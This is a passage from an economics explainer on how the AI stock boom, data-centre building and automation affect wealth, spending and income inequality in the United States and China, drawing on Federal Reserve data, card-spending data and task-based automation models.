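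Foreign ownership spreads the gains beyond the United States, but mostly to other rich countries. Norway's government owns shares in thousands of companies through its oil fund, so even Norwegians who have never bought a share benefit indirectly. Few people in Nigeria have anything comparable. The German insurer Allianz estimates that the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, accounted for 51.4% of the worldwide growth in households' financial assets in 2025 (Randall, 2026, *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk*). Rising share prices may therefore be widening the wealth gap between countries faster than differences in AI use are widening the income gap.

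### Has share ownership broadened?

Share ownership has become more widespread over the past two decades. The Investment Company Institute's *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States* reports that the number of households owning mutual funds or similar products rose from 50.6 million to 76.0 million in 2025, with significant growth among those on low and middle incomes. The institute represents the fund industry, which has an interest in this finding, but the Federal Reserve's surveys also show a long rise in share ownership.

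However, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of families owning any stock, including through retirement accounts, fell from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025. The share owning individual companies' stock directly fell from 21% to 19%, still above the 15.2% of 2019. Direct ownership has stayed at around 20% for three decades, according to The Motley Fool, so the long rise in stock ownership must have come mainly through funds and retirement accounts.

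The number of families who own stock is a poor guide to who gains, because the amounts they own are so unequal. Among families who owned stock directly in 2025, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300. 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026) reports that in 2022 only 34% of families in the bottom half by income owned any stock, compared with 95% in the top tenth. The median holding in the bottom half was $12,600, which must refer only to families with some stock. If the market rises by 20%, a family with that much gains about $2,500, while the roughly two-thirds of families in the bottom half who own no stock gain nothing.

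The bottom half's share of wealth has more than doubled since its low point after the housing crash, but nearly all of that recovery came before the AI boom. The share had already reached 2.2% by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It was 2.5% at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Half of American Households Hold 97.5% of the National Wealth* (2025). By mid-2026 it was 2.3%.

It also had little to do with shares. Most of the bottom half's wealth is in homes with mortgages, and debt magnifies the effect of price changes on wealth. A family with a $200,000 house and a $190,000 mortgage has $10,000 of wealth. If the house's price rises 10%, the family has $30,000, three times as much. If the price falls 10%, the family owes $10,000 more than the house is worth.

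The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey shows less dramatic changes in household wealth than its quarterly estimates. After inflation, median net worth rose by 2% between 2022 and 2025 and mean net worth by 7%, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). Median wealth fell by 6% among the lowest-earning fifth of families and rose by 31% among the highest-earning tenth. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) also found that income inequality decreased slightly, so the gaps in income and wealth don't seem to have moved together.

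Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects to the survey's summary because the median wealth of the poorest quarter fell by 56%. Those families typically have only a few thousand dollars, so losing half of it is bad for them but barely affects the national distribution of wealth. The survey also finished before the $10.7 trillion jump in 2026, so "little changed" may have been a fair description of 2025 but out of date when it appeared.

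ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that stock market gains helped make families headed by someone aged 75 or over the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families' wealth fell. Some young people will inherit these gains, but those with poor parents will not.

### Do paper gains count as inequality?

A paper gain is a rise in the value of something its owner hasn't sold. One reason to ignore it is that the owner may be no better off. In the earlier example, if investors accepted a return of 8% instead of 10%, the $100 share would rise to $125 while still paying $10 a year. Someone who planned to keep it forever would receive the same income as before.

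This objection is weaker for the AI boom. When a share price rises because investors expect higher profits, the owner can expect more income even if she never sells. Falling interest rates also can't explain the latest gains, since the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3% at the end of September 2026, a level rarely seen since 2002.

Paper wealth is also useful in the meantime. Owners can sell shares, borrow against them or spend more freely because they feel secure, and a large enough holding gives them control of a company. Americans generally owe no tax on the gain until they sell. A household that is $4 million richer on paper has options that its neighbours lack, so it seems right to count the gain towards wealth inequality for as long as it lasts, but it would be wrong to treat it as income already received.

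These gains may not last. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. A similar fall in the market would therefore wipe out a larger share of household wealth now than it did then. Zwick suspects that the widening gap at the top comes from "very specific economic shocks" and may not be permanent.

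A fall in share prices can reduce measured inequality without anyone gaining. If shares outside retirement accounts lost 30% of their value and nothing else changed, the average household in the top 1% would lose about $7 million, and the group's share of all wealth would drop from 32.5% to about 30%. Households in the bottom half would lose up to $2,800 on average, but their share of wealth would rise from 2.3% to nearly 2.5%.

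People could also lose their jobs in the crash, as companies cancelled data centres and wealthy households spent less. A builder who lost a $40,000 job would be much worse off, but his loss would show up in wealth statistics only gradually, as he used up his savings or borrowed. If he had no savings, it might barely show up at all.

The effects of the crash would depend on its cause as much as its size. If AI worked well but competition drove its price down, shareholders would lose profits they had expected, but some of that value would go to customers through cheaper products. If AI turned out to be less useful than investors had hoped, shareholders would lose the expected profits and nobody else would gain them.

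## Is there a K-shaped economy, and is AI the cause?

In a K-shaped economy, richer households' finances improve while poorer households' finances stagnate or get worse, like the two arms of the letter. Commentators began using the term in 2020, during the pandemic. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?*, says it originally meant that the rich were getting richer while the poor got poorer. Many people now use it for any growing inequality, even when both groups are better off.

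The term became popular in 2025, as share prices rose and hiring slowed. It can refer to wealth, pay or spending. For wealth, the looser meaning clearly fits, since most of the gain in share prices has gone to people who were already rich. The argument is mostly about spending. Consumers account for about two-thirds of national spending, according to EconoFact. If the economy relies on a few rich households, and those households rely on AI shares, a fall in those shares could cause a recession.

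### How much of the spending do the rich do?

The most quoted figures come from Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics. He estimates that the highest-income 10% of Americans accounted for 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). He puts the top 20%'s share at 60%, up from 50% in the run-up to the internet bubble (Fortune, 2026). *Scott Bessent just declared the K-shaped economy is over* (Pringle, 2026) reports that spending by people earning $200,000 or more rose by nearly 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while spending by the bottom 80% didn't rise.

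Moody's estimates each income group's spending from its income and saving, without observing purchases. To estimate saving, it combines Federal Reserve data on flows of money into financial assets with a survey of who owns those assets (Horwich 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*). It then subtracts each group's saving from its disposable income (income after tax) and counts the rest as spending.

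Any error in estimating saving therefore causes an equal error in estimating spending. If a group has $100 after tax and saves $30, but Moody's estimates that it saves only $10, Moody's will estimate its spending at $90 instead of $70.

Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, points out that most estimates give the top tenth only 30% to 37% of disposable income. Its share of spending should be lower still, because richer people save more. Suppose all households together have $100 of disposable income and save $3, and the top tenth gets $37 of that income. To account for 45.8% of spending, Moody's figure, the top tenth would have to spend $44, a fifth more than its income. Everyone else would spend about $53 of their $63, saving a sixth of their income. Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but it is hard to believe that the other 90% save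 that much.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys households about their spending, gets a far lower figure. That figure is probably too low, because the survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, and the richest people are the most reluctant to answer. A prototype government series scales the survey results up to match the national totals.

| Estimate | Top tenth's share | Top fifth's share, average for the 2020s |
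|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% |
| Dallas Fed, using a version of Moody's method | not given | 56.5% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% |
| Survey scaled up to national totals | 25.7% (2023) | not given |

Zandi says he is more confident about the trend than the level, and that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of 45%. But he has less support for the trend, which a K-shaped economy requires. The scaled-up series gives the top tenth 26.3% in 2000, slightly more than in 2023. The Dallas Fed found that the top fifth's share was already 53% by the 1990s. Beacon Economics, a consultancy, calls Moody's estimate almost certainly wrong in both level and trend.

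The recession warning depends less on which figures are right, because a 5% cut in spending by the top fifth would hurt the economy on either set. Total spending would fall by 3% on Zandi's figures and by 1.9% on the survey's.

### What the card data show

Bank of America tracks its customers' card spending and sorts them into thirds by estimated income. In mid-2025, a gap in spending growth opened between higher- and lower-income households. That December, higher-income households spent 2.4% more than a year earlier and lower-income households 0.4% more, according to the Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026). The data cover one bank's customers and leave out most rent payments.

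The New York Fed instead uses a panel of 200,000 households. Its post *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* concludes that households earning over $125,000 have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. Horwich sees a subtle trend, if any, in the same series. Since 2020, retail spending has risen by 36% among high-income households and 29% among low-income ones, so high-income spending has grown by about 5% relative to low-income spending. In Moody's data, the top tenth's spending rose by 62% over roughly the same period.

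Some of this disagreement may come from the size of the groups being compared. The top third of households includes many couples with two ordinary salaries. If only the top few per cent are pulling ahead of everyone else, a comparison of thirds will barely show it.

### Did the K-shaped economy end in 2026?

On 4 August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the K-shaped economy was "definitively" over and was becoming C-shaped, with low earners catching up. *Bessent said the K-shaped economy 'is over.' Here's what financial experts say* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) traces the term "C-shaped" to the head of Hilton, who used it in April to describe growing demand for cheaper hotels. Bessent applied it to wages, saying that the lowest-paid quarter of workers had received raises of 5.5% in a year, three times as much as the best-paid quarter.

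Pringle answered with Atlanta Fed figures showing slightly faster wage growth at the top. But those figures are 12-month averages, so a recent improvement at the bottom would take a while to appear. Zandi's statement in July that the K was "firmly intact" also relied on older data, which ended in March.

The card data suggest that lower-income households began to catch up after that. In April, after-tax pay was growing by 6% among Bank of America's higher-income customers and by 1.5% among its lower-income ones, the widest gap since 2015 (Rappeport, 2026, *Bessent declares widening gap between rich and poor 'dead'*). The Bank of America Institute's August *Consumer Checkpoint* shows that by July, lower-income households' after-tax pay was growing by 5.2%, faster than higher-income households' for the first time since December 2024. Lower-income households' spending was up 5.4%, compared with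 4.9% for the middle third. Only the top 5% of earners were still pulling ahead.

Equal growth in spending doesn't mean that poorer households have caught up. Aditya Bhave, Bank of America's chief US economist, noted that the gap had opened in June 2025, so later comparisons start from a low base. Suppose a rich and a poor household each spend 100. In the first year the rich household's spending rises to 103 and the poor one's stays at 100. In the second year both spend 5% more, about 108 and 105, so the gap between them hasn't narrowed even though their spending grew at the same rate.

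Bhave also credited June's drop in petrol prices, and stronger job growth or less tax withheld from pay. The help from petrol didn't last, as petrol cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier, according to Averre (2026), in *Why America’s Black Friday boom is not what it seems*.

Other economists suspected that poorer households were borrowing to keep up. Ramirez Uribe reports that credit-card debt had risen 60% in five years. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) relays warnings that credit use may be hiding the real situation. Bank of America's data give only limited support to the idea that poorer households were borrowing to keep up. More of its customers were making just the minimum payment, but more were also paying off their whole balance each month, in every income group. Savings had fallen only slightly.

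Bessent's critics were right that the average worker wasn't getting ahead. Around the time he spoke, average pay was rising by 3.2% a year and prices by 3.4%. Averre reports that the purchasing power of an hour's pay then fell in August and September and didn't grow in October. But the pay gap can narrow even when average real pay falls, and Bessent had some evidence that it was narrowing. One measure NPR describes showed weekly earnings after inflation rising for low earners and falling for high earners.

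The latest figures support Bessent's view more than those from August did. In the week of Thanksgiving and Black Friday, lower-income households spent 5.8% more on holiday shopping than a year earlier, while higher-income households spent 4.9% more, according to Bank of America data reported in *低收入者引领假期消费增长 逆转K型经济格局* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Higher-income households' spending had grown faster in 2024 and 2025.

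However, people can spend more and still be worse off. Higher prices account for about half of the growth in holiday spending, according to Mastercard figures in *Gen Z and millennials will make up half of holiday spending* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and shoppers are switching to cheaper products more than at any time since 2021. In the first month of the Iran war, according to a study covered by PBS News, lower-income Americans bought much less petrol but still spent more on it, which looks like a recovery in card data.

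### How large is the wealth effect?

Spending by the top 5% is now growing faster than their pay, which Bank of America attributes mainly to rising share prices. People spend more when what they own becomes more valuable, which economists call the wealth effect. They may sell some shares or feel less need to save. Peck and Phillips report that people in JPMorgan Chase's data are twice as likely as in 2019 to withdraw more from their investment accounts than they deposit.

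Peck and Phillips also cite two estimates of the effect that seem hard to reconcile. Krishna Guha, head of economics at the investment bank Evercore ISI, says that wealth effects drive half of consumption growth. A Federal Reserve note found that each dollar of stock-market gains adds about one cent of spending.

The note is Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*. They fitted this equation to quarterly national data going back to 1964:

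(C − T) / (Y − T) = α + β × W / (Y − T) + error

C is consumer spending, Y is disposable income, T is government payments to households, and W is household wealth. β is the extra yearly spending that goes with an extra dollar of wealth. It was 3.3 cents before 2012 and has been 2.7 cents since. Beach and colleagues also estimated β by type of wealth and got about 5 cents for housing and slightly over 1 cent for shares.

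To compare this with Guha's claim, we need the growth in spending and share values. Official figures quoted by RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, put consumer spending at $22 trillion a year in April 2026. If it grew by 2.4% after inflation, as Zandi's figures imply (4% growth on 60% of spending and none on the rest), the increase was about $530 billion. Household shareholdings rose by roughly $14 trillion in the year to mid-2026, assuming the 2025 gain was spread evenly over the year.

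| Extra spending per dollar of share gains | Total extra spending | Share of real consumption growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cents (Beach and colleagues' estimate for shares) | $170 billion | 32% |
| 1.9 cents (what Guha's half requires) | $265 billion | 50% |
| 2.7 cents (Beach and colleagues' estimate for all wealth) | $380 billion | 71% |

The two claims are closer than they sound, because one cent on each of 14 trillion dollars is $140 billion. The effect needed to produce Guha's half is less than twice the note's estimate for shares. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) attributes "almost a third" of spending growth since the pandemic to gains in wealth, which is close to the figure in the first row. But Guha's claim works only for growth after inflation. Before inflation, consumption grew by about $1.1 trillion, and producing half of that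 would take an effect of almost 4 cents per dollar.

Timing also counts against Guha's estimate. RSM cites research in which stock gains start to affect spending within a quarter but take one to two years to have their full effect, so much of the huge gain in the second quarter of 2026 can't have affected spending yet. If spending in 2026 mostly reflects the $9 trillion gained in 2025, the note's estimate for shares implies that those gains explain about a fifth of real growth. For them to explain half, as Guha estimates, people would have to spend nearly 3 cents of each dollar gained. A fifth to a third seems more likely than a half.

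The effect could be larger now than in the past. Peter Atwater, the economist who popularised the K, told Fortune (2025) that rich people's wealth now feels permanent to them, which would make them more willing to spend it. Oxford Economics also thinks wealth effects have strengthened over the past 15 years. But Beach and colleagues find that they have weakened, because a larger share of wealth now belongs to people who spend little of each extra dollar.

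It is also unclear who does the extra spending. RSM estimates that the top fifth of earners account for 75% of the spending generated by the stock rally, a figure Pringle quotes against Bessent. But RSM appears to have adjusted for share ownership twice. Its starting figures, 0.65 cents for the top fifth and 1.49 cents for everyone else, match what each group contributes after adjusting for how many shares it owns, but RSM then multiplies them by ownership again.

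The note's actual estimates are 0.8 cents of spending for each dollar of the top fifth's wealth and 7.5 cents for each dollar of everyone else's. RSM says the top fifth owns 87% of shares, so a dollar of stock gains would add about 1.7 cents of spending (0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 7.5), with the top fifth accounting for only about 40% of it. The boom would then have hardly widened the gap in spending. But 7.5 cents is probably too high for shares, because most of the bottom 80% have more of their wealth in homes. The top fifth's true share of the added spending could be well above or below half.

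Only part of the wealth effect comes from AI. AI accounts for between 44% and two-thirds of the rise in shares, according to the rough estimates in the previous section. If share gains explain a fifth to a third of real consumption growth, AI accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of that growth.

### Separating AI from other causes

AI can't have started the K-shaped economy. People were using the term two years before ChatGPT came out, and the gap in the New York Fed's data opened mainly in 2023, when few households had made much money from AI. Since then AI has helped lift the upper arm of the K, but it has had much less effect on the lower one.

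Higher energy prices have probably hurt poorer households more. Suppose a family with an income of $40,000 used to spend $2,500 a year on petrol, and a family with an income of $250,000 spent $5,000. If both keep driving as much as before, a 37.4% price rise costs the first family an extra 2.3% of its income and the second an extra 0.7%. Rappeport blames the war in Iran for the price of petrol, and says tariffs have added to overall inflation.

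The 2025 tax law helps many low-paid workers by exempting some tips and overtime pay from tax, but nearly 60% of its benefits go to people with incomes of about $217,000 or more, according to the Tax Policy Center. Pringle reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both thought higher petrol prices had cancelled out almost all of the promised windfall. Part of the summer's rise in poorer households' after-tax pay may also have come from lower tax withholding rather than from employers paying more.

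Rising house prices may have added as much to spending as gains across the whole stock market. Since the end of 2022, Americans' homes have gained $7.9 trillion in value and their shares $35.4 trillion. If people spend about 5 cents more a year for each dollar their homes gain and 1.2 cents more for each dollar their shares gain, each would add about $400 billion a year to spending. Homes are more widely owned than shares, so the spending from housing gains is less concentrated at the top, but renters gain nothing and may pay more.

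High interest rates also help people with savings and hurt people with card debt. Inflation is an obvious reason rates are high, but AI may contribute a little, because borrowing by AI-related companies competes for savers' money. *The rising risk of the AI-versus-everything-else economy* (Phillips, 2026) reports that these companies accounted for more than half of net new investment-grade corporate bonds in the first eight months of 2026.

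Without AI, the richest Americans would have less wealth and would probably spend somewhat less, so the top of the K would be flatter. The bottom would look about the same, because poorer households would still have faced much the same prices for petrol and groceries.

### Where the data-centre money goes

AI also affects the economy through the building of data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates that this building had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by November, and that the accompanying stock-market boom had added about another 0.3%. In a $32 trillion economy, each effect is worth about $95 billion a year. Applying the Federal Reserve's estimate of 1.2 cents to AI's part of the gain in shares gives a similar figure for the stock-market effect, so Furman's estimate fits the Federal Reserve's better than it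 fits Guha's.

The building half is small relative to the investment boom because most of the money buys imports. If a company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to it. The wages and profits from making the servers go to people in Taiwan.

Construction work is more likely to pay Americans. The official construction figures that Phillips uses include labour, materials and contractors' profits, but not servers, racks, chips or memory. But national figures don't measure how much of the money stays where the data centres are.

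Suppose a rural county gets a $10 billion data centre, and $7 billion is spent on imported equipment and $3 billion on the building. If a third of the building cost is wages, the $1 billion in wages would pay 5,000 people $100,000 a year for two years. Many may be electricians from other states who spend most of their pay back home. Once the data centre opens, it might employ 200 people. The county could collect property tax for decades, unless it waived the tax to attract the project. Landowners and motel owners would earn more during construction, while tenants might face higher rents.

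The boom may also fail to help the people who most need work. In late 2025, Fortune (2025) described data-centre construction soaring while factories laid off workers and home sales were weak. Unlike an unemployed electrician, a machine operator with a mortgage and no electrical training probably can't follow the construction jobs.

### China's K

In China, the debate is more about industries than households. In *热AI，冷消费* ("Hot AI, Cold Consumption"), an essay in the business magazine *Caijing*, Liu (2026) puts AI, semiconductors and advanced equipment on the rising arm of the K, and property, some traditional manufacturing and services for domestic customers on the falling arm. Technology companies' profits have improved, but not much of the money has reached households as wages, so consumers still spend cautiously. Cities where innovative companies cluster are also pulling ahead of regions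 that depend on older industries.

AI caused neither China's property slump nor America's petrol prices. But the slump makes China's case different from America's. Rising house prices have supported American spending, while property, China's old source of investment, jobs and income, has been shrinking. China's new industries are too small to replace it quickly. Liu puts new industries and business models at about 18% of GDP in 2025.

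Liu sees two ways the gap could close. The AI boom could cool or the old industries could briefly recover, which would close the gap without fixing anything. Or AI could spread into ordinary factories and services and raise their workers' pay. He thinks the second will require government help, including training and better unemployment insurance, and estimates that China needs an extra 4 trillion yuan of demand a year until the new industries can support the economy.

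## How can automation move income from workers to owners?

When a machine takes over a task, the money that paid a worker to do it goes to the machine's owner instead. Workers as a group can still end up better paid, but only if automation raises the economy's productivity enough to make up for the work they lose.

Much of the research on this question builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, everything an economy produces comes from many tasks, such as welding a joint or reviewing a contract. Labour or capital does each task, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes machines, buildings and software, so AI counts as capital.

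### The task model

In the simplest version, each task gets a fixed share of all spending. If AI halves the price of a contract review, for example, customers buy twice as many reviews and the total bill stays the same. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60% of all income and owners receive 40%. The labour share, s, is simply the share of tasks that people do, and average pay is:

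average pay = s × Y / L

Here Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Automation lowers s, because people do fewer tasks, but it also raises Y by making production cheaper. New tasks, such as checking an AI's work, raise s again if people do them.

Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million and earn $60,000 each. AI then takes over ten of their 60 tasks, so their share of income, s, falls from 60% to 50%. Output must rise by 20% to keep their pay the same, because 60 divided by 50 is 1.2.

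| | Labour share | Output | Average pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | $10.0 million | $60,000 | $4.0 million |
| Output rises 5% | 50% | $10.5 million | $52,500 | $5.25 million |
| Output rises 20% | 50% | $12.0 million | $60,000 | $6.0 million |
| Output rises 30% | 50% | $13.0 million | $65,000 | $6.5 million |
| Output rises 5%, with five new tasks for people | 55% | $10.5 million | $57,750 | $4.7 million |

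When output rises by exactly 20%, workers are no worse off, but owners have 50% more. (In the last row, five old tasks that machines did disappear, so the total stays at 100.)

The worst case for workers is automation that barely saves money. A firm that pays someone $100 for a task will switch to a machine that does it for $98. The economy gains $2, but workers lose $100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

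### Why the supply of capital matters

Cost savings alone would rarely raise output by 20%. If AI takes over a tenth of all tasks and does them 30% more cheaply, it saves only about 3%. The rest has to come from building more capital, which is why pay depends so much on how easily an economy can do that. For small changes, the gain in productivity divides like this:

productivity gain ≈ s × rise in pay + (1 − s) × rise in the cost of renting capital

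Productivity here means how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose it rises by 3% and labour's share of income, s, is 60%. If the cost of renting capital stays the same, pay rises by 5%. If that cost rises by 7.5%, pay doesn't change, and if it rises by more than 7.5%, pay falls.

Pay can therefore rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the textbook case, savers provide as much capital as firms want at the usual return, so workers eventually get the whole productivity gain. But if chips, electricity and data centres stay scarce, their owners can charge more and keep much of the gain.

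### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues apply the task model to the United States and describe three scenarios, without saying how likely each is. They work with Anthropic, which benefits when people expect a lot from AI.

AI affects only what they call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. Their scenarios for 2030 rest on these assumptions:

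| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people and firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |

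The third row, AI's share, is the product of the first two. Korinek and colleagues estimate that this share was 1.4% in mid-2026 (14% of tasks, with AI used for a tenth of them), so it would have to nearly triple to reach even the modest scenario.

The table below compares each scenario with the same economy without AI, where labour would receive 60% of income and unemployment would be 3.8%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
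|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Average pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Average pay in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third larger, but workers' total earnings are about the same as they would be without AI. Owners get essentially all of the gain, and they also get most of it in the milder scenarios. If income without AI is 100, the substantial scenario adds about 0.8 for workers and 7.6 for owners, and the modest one adds about 0.4 and 1.2. However, some of the extra capital income goes to financing and maintaining new equipment, and the extreme scenario needs 56% more capital.

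In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of human tasks and automates nine-tenths of those, or 27%. In the simple model, that would cut the labour share from 60% to about 44%. But Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task gets cheaper, customers buy only a little more of it, so total spending on it falls. A larger share of spending then goes to tasks that people still do, which would leave the labour share at 49% if capital were unlimited. But capital is scarce, so its rental cost rises and the labour share ends up at 45%.

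Workers' total income doesn't change, but a large amount of it moves from cognitive workers to other workers. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31%, because fewer of them have jobs and the jobs pay less. Electricians, nurses' aides and others whose work AI can't do become relatively scarce and earn much more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They point out that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

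### How sensitive are the results?

The results depend heavily on how quickly the supply of capital responds. Korinek and colleagues assume that it grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental cost. They chose a fairly high number because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it around the world. But they also tested others:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental cost | Average pay, substantial | Average pay, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
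|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The labour share falls in every row, but average pay can go either way. (These averages cover only people with jobs. In the main version of the extreme scenario, average pay rises by 9.7%, but about 8% fewer people are working, which is why total labour income hardly changes.)

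Workers can do worse with less powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI from the substantial scenario with scarce capital, 90% automation, no new tasks and very slow job search. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income was about 7% lower.

The model leaves out several things that could make matters worse. It doesn't account for laid-off workers spending less, which could cost other people their jobs, and it assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the new occupation's full wage. It also omits rapid progress in robotics, which could reduce the gains for electricians and builders. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest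 scenario already understated what the data show.

### How automation makes fortunes grow faster

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation can also increase inequality by raising the return on wealth. They think this higher return matters much more than the direct shift of income from workers to owners, because it makes fortunes grow faster for many years.

In their model, people build up wealth but sometimes lose it, for example because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Someone has to keep replacing the lost fortunes, and people save enough to do that only if the return is high enough:

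return on wealth = ρ + p × σ × k

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, p is the chance of losing a fortune in a given year, and σ measures how much people dislike postponing spending. The last term, k, is capital's share of income after subtracting depreciation. If p is 4.5% and σ is 2, an 8-percentage-point rise in k raises the return by about 0.7 percentage points.

Moll and colleagues model automation that raises capital's share of income before depreciation from 34.5% to 43%, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assume that machines do the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than workers. In the model, output rises by 11% and the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, but average pay ends up 1% lower.

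A family that reinvests all its returns for 30 years turns $1 million into $6.6 million at 6.5% a year, and into $8.1 million at 7.2%. A family with no savings gets only the lower pay.

Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, even though interest rates fell for most of those years. They point out that rich people own businesses and shares as well as government bonds. In a fuller version of their model, automation produces about three-quarters of the increase in inequality among top incomes. But they chose the amount of automation to match the whole fall in the labour share, so if something else caused part of that fall, automation explains less of the inequality.

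### Wages could become more equal while wealth becomes less equal

Earlier automation made both wages and wealth less equal. AI may make wealth less equal but not wages, because more of the work it can do is well paid. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), adapts Moll and colleagues' model to the United Kingdom. About 60% of British workers at the 90th percentile of income are in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Better-paid workers also own far more shares.

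The table gives their results, with the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Change in wage Gini | Change in wealth Gini | Change in capital share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980 to 2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 |
| AI on the same scale | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 |
| AI that also makes well-paid workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 |
| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 |

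In the second row, highly paid workers earn less from their jobs, but the richest more than make up for it with income from capital. A lawyer with a large share portfolio could lose part of her salary and still get richer, while a colleague on the same salary who is paying off student loans would be worse off.

The last row has the largest effects because firms adopt more AI when it saves them more money, and replacing an hour of a banker's time saves more than replacing an hour of a clerk's. Output rises by 20.7%, but average pay falls by 0.5%.

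The size of these effects depends mostly on assumptions. Rockall and colleagues have no data on how far AI will raise the capital share, so in the simpler versions of their model they assume that AI will raise it as much as earlier automation did. In versions where firms choose whether to adopt AI, the researchers assume that the cost of adopting it falls by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did. Nobody in the model can change occupation or become unemployed, and AI creates no new kinds of job.

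The more reliable finding is that wage inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions, because wage inequality depends on whose work is automated and wealth inequality depends on who owns the capital. Even the fall in wage inequality is uncertain. It almost disappears when AI makes well-paid workers more valuable, and the clearest sign of harm so far in American payroll data is among beginners, not highly paid senior staff.

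Rockall and colleagues also tested a 15% tax on capital. It lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cut output by 26.9%, more than AI had added. The loss is so large partly because firms in the model respond strongly to the cost of capital, so it isn't a reliable guide to what a real tax would do.

### New tasks and competition

The most important reason for optimism is that technology has always created new jobs, such as app developer, a job nobody had in 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo, cited by Korinek and colleagues, estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, however, only about one new task appeared for every two that machines took over.

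New tasks make a big difference to the labour share in the model. In the substantial scenario, one new task appears for every four that AI automates, and the labour share falls to 56%. If one new task appeared for every task automated, the same equations would give a slight rise, to about 61%. But new tasks only help workers if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. For example, an AI that learns quickly might take over the job of checking other AIs before many people have trained for it.

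Competition will force firms to pass their savings on to customers, most of whom are workers, but these models already assume that. Suppose a contract review costs $100 in a lawyer's time, and AI can do it for $20 of computing. Competition brings the price down to $20, so customers save $80 and everyone's pay buys a little more. The $20 they still pay goes to whoever owns the computers, not to lawyers.

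Workers would do worse without competition among AI companies. If a single company could charge $60 for the review, customers would save only $40 and the company's owners would get the other $40. AI companies seem to have little power to raise prices this way, at least for consumers.

### Could AI's total effect be too small to matter?

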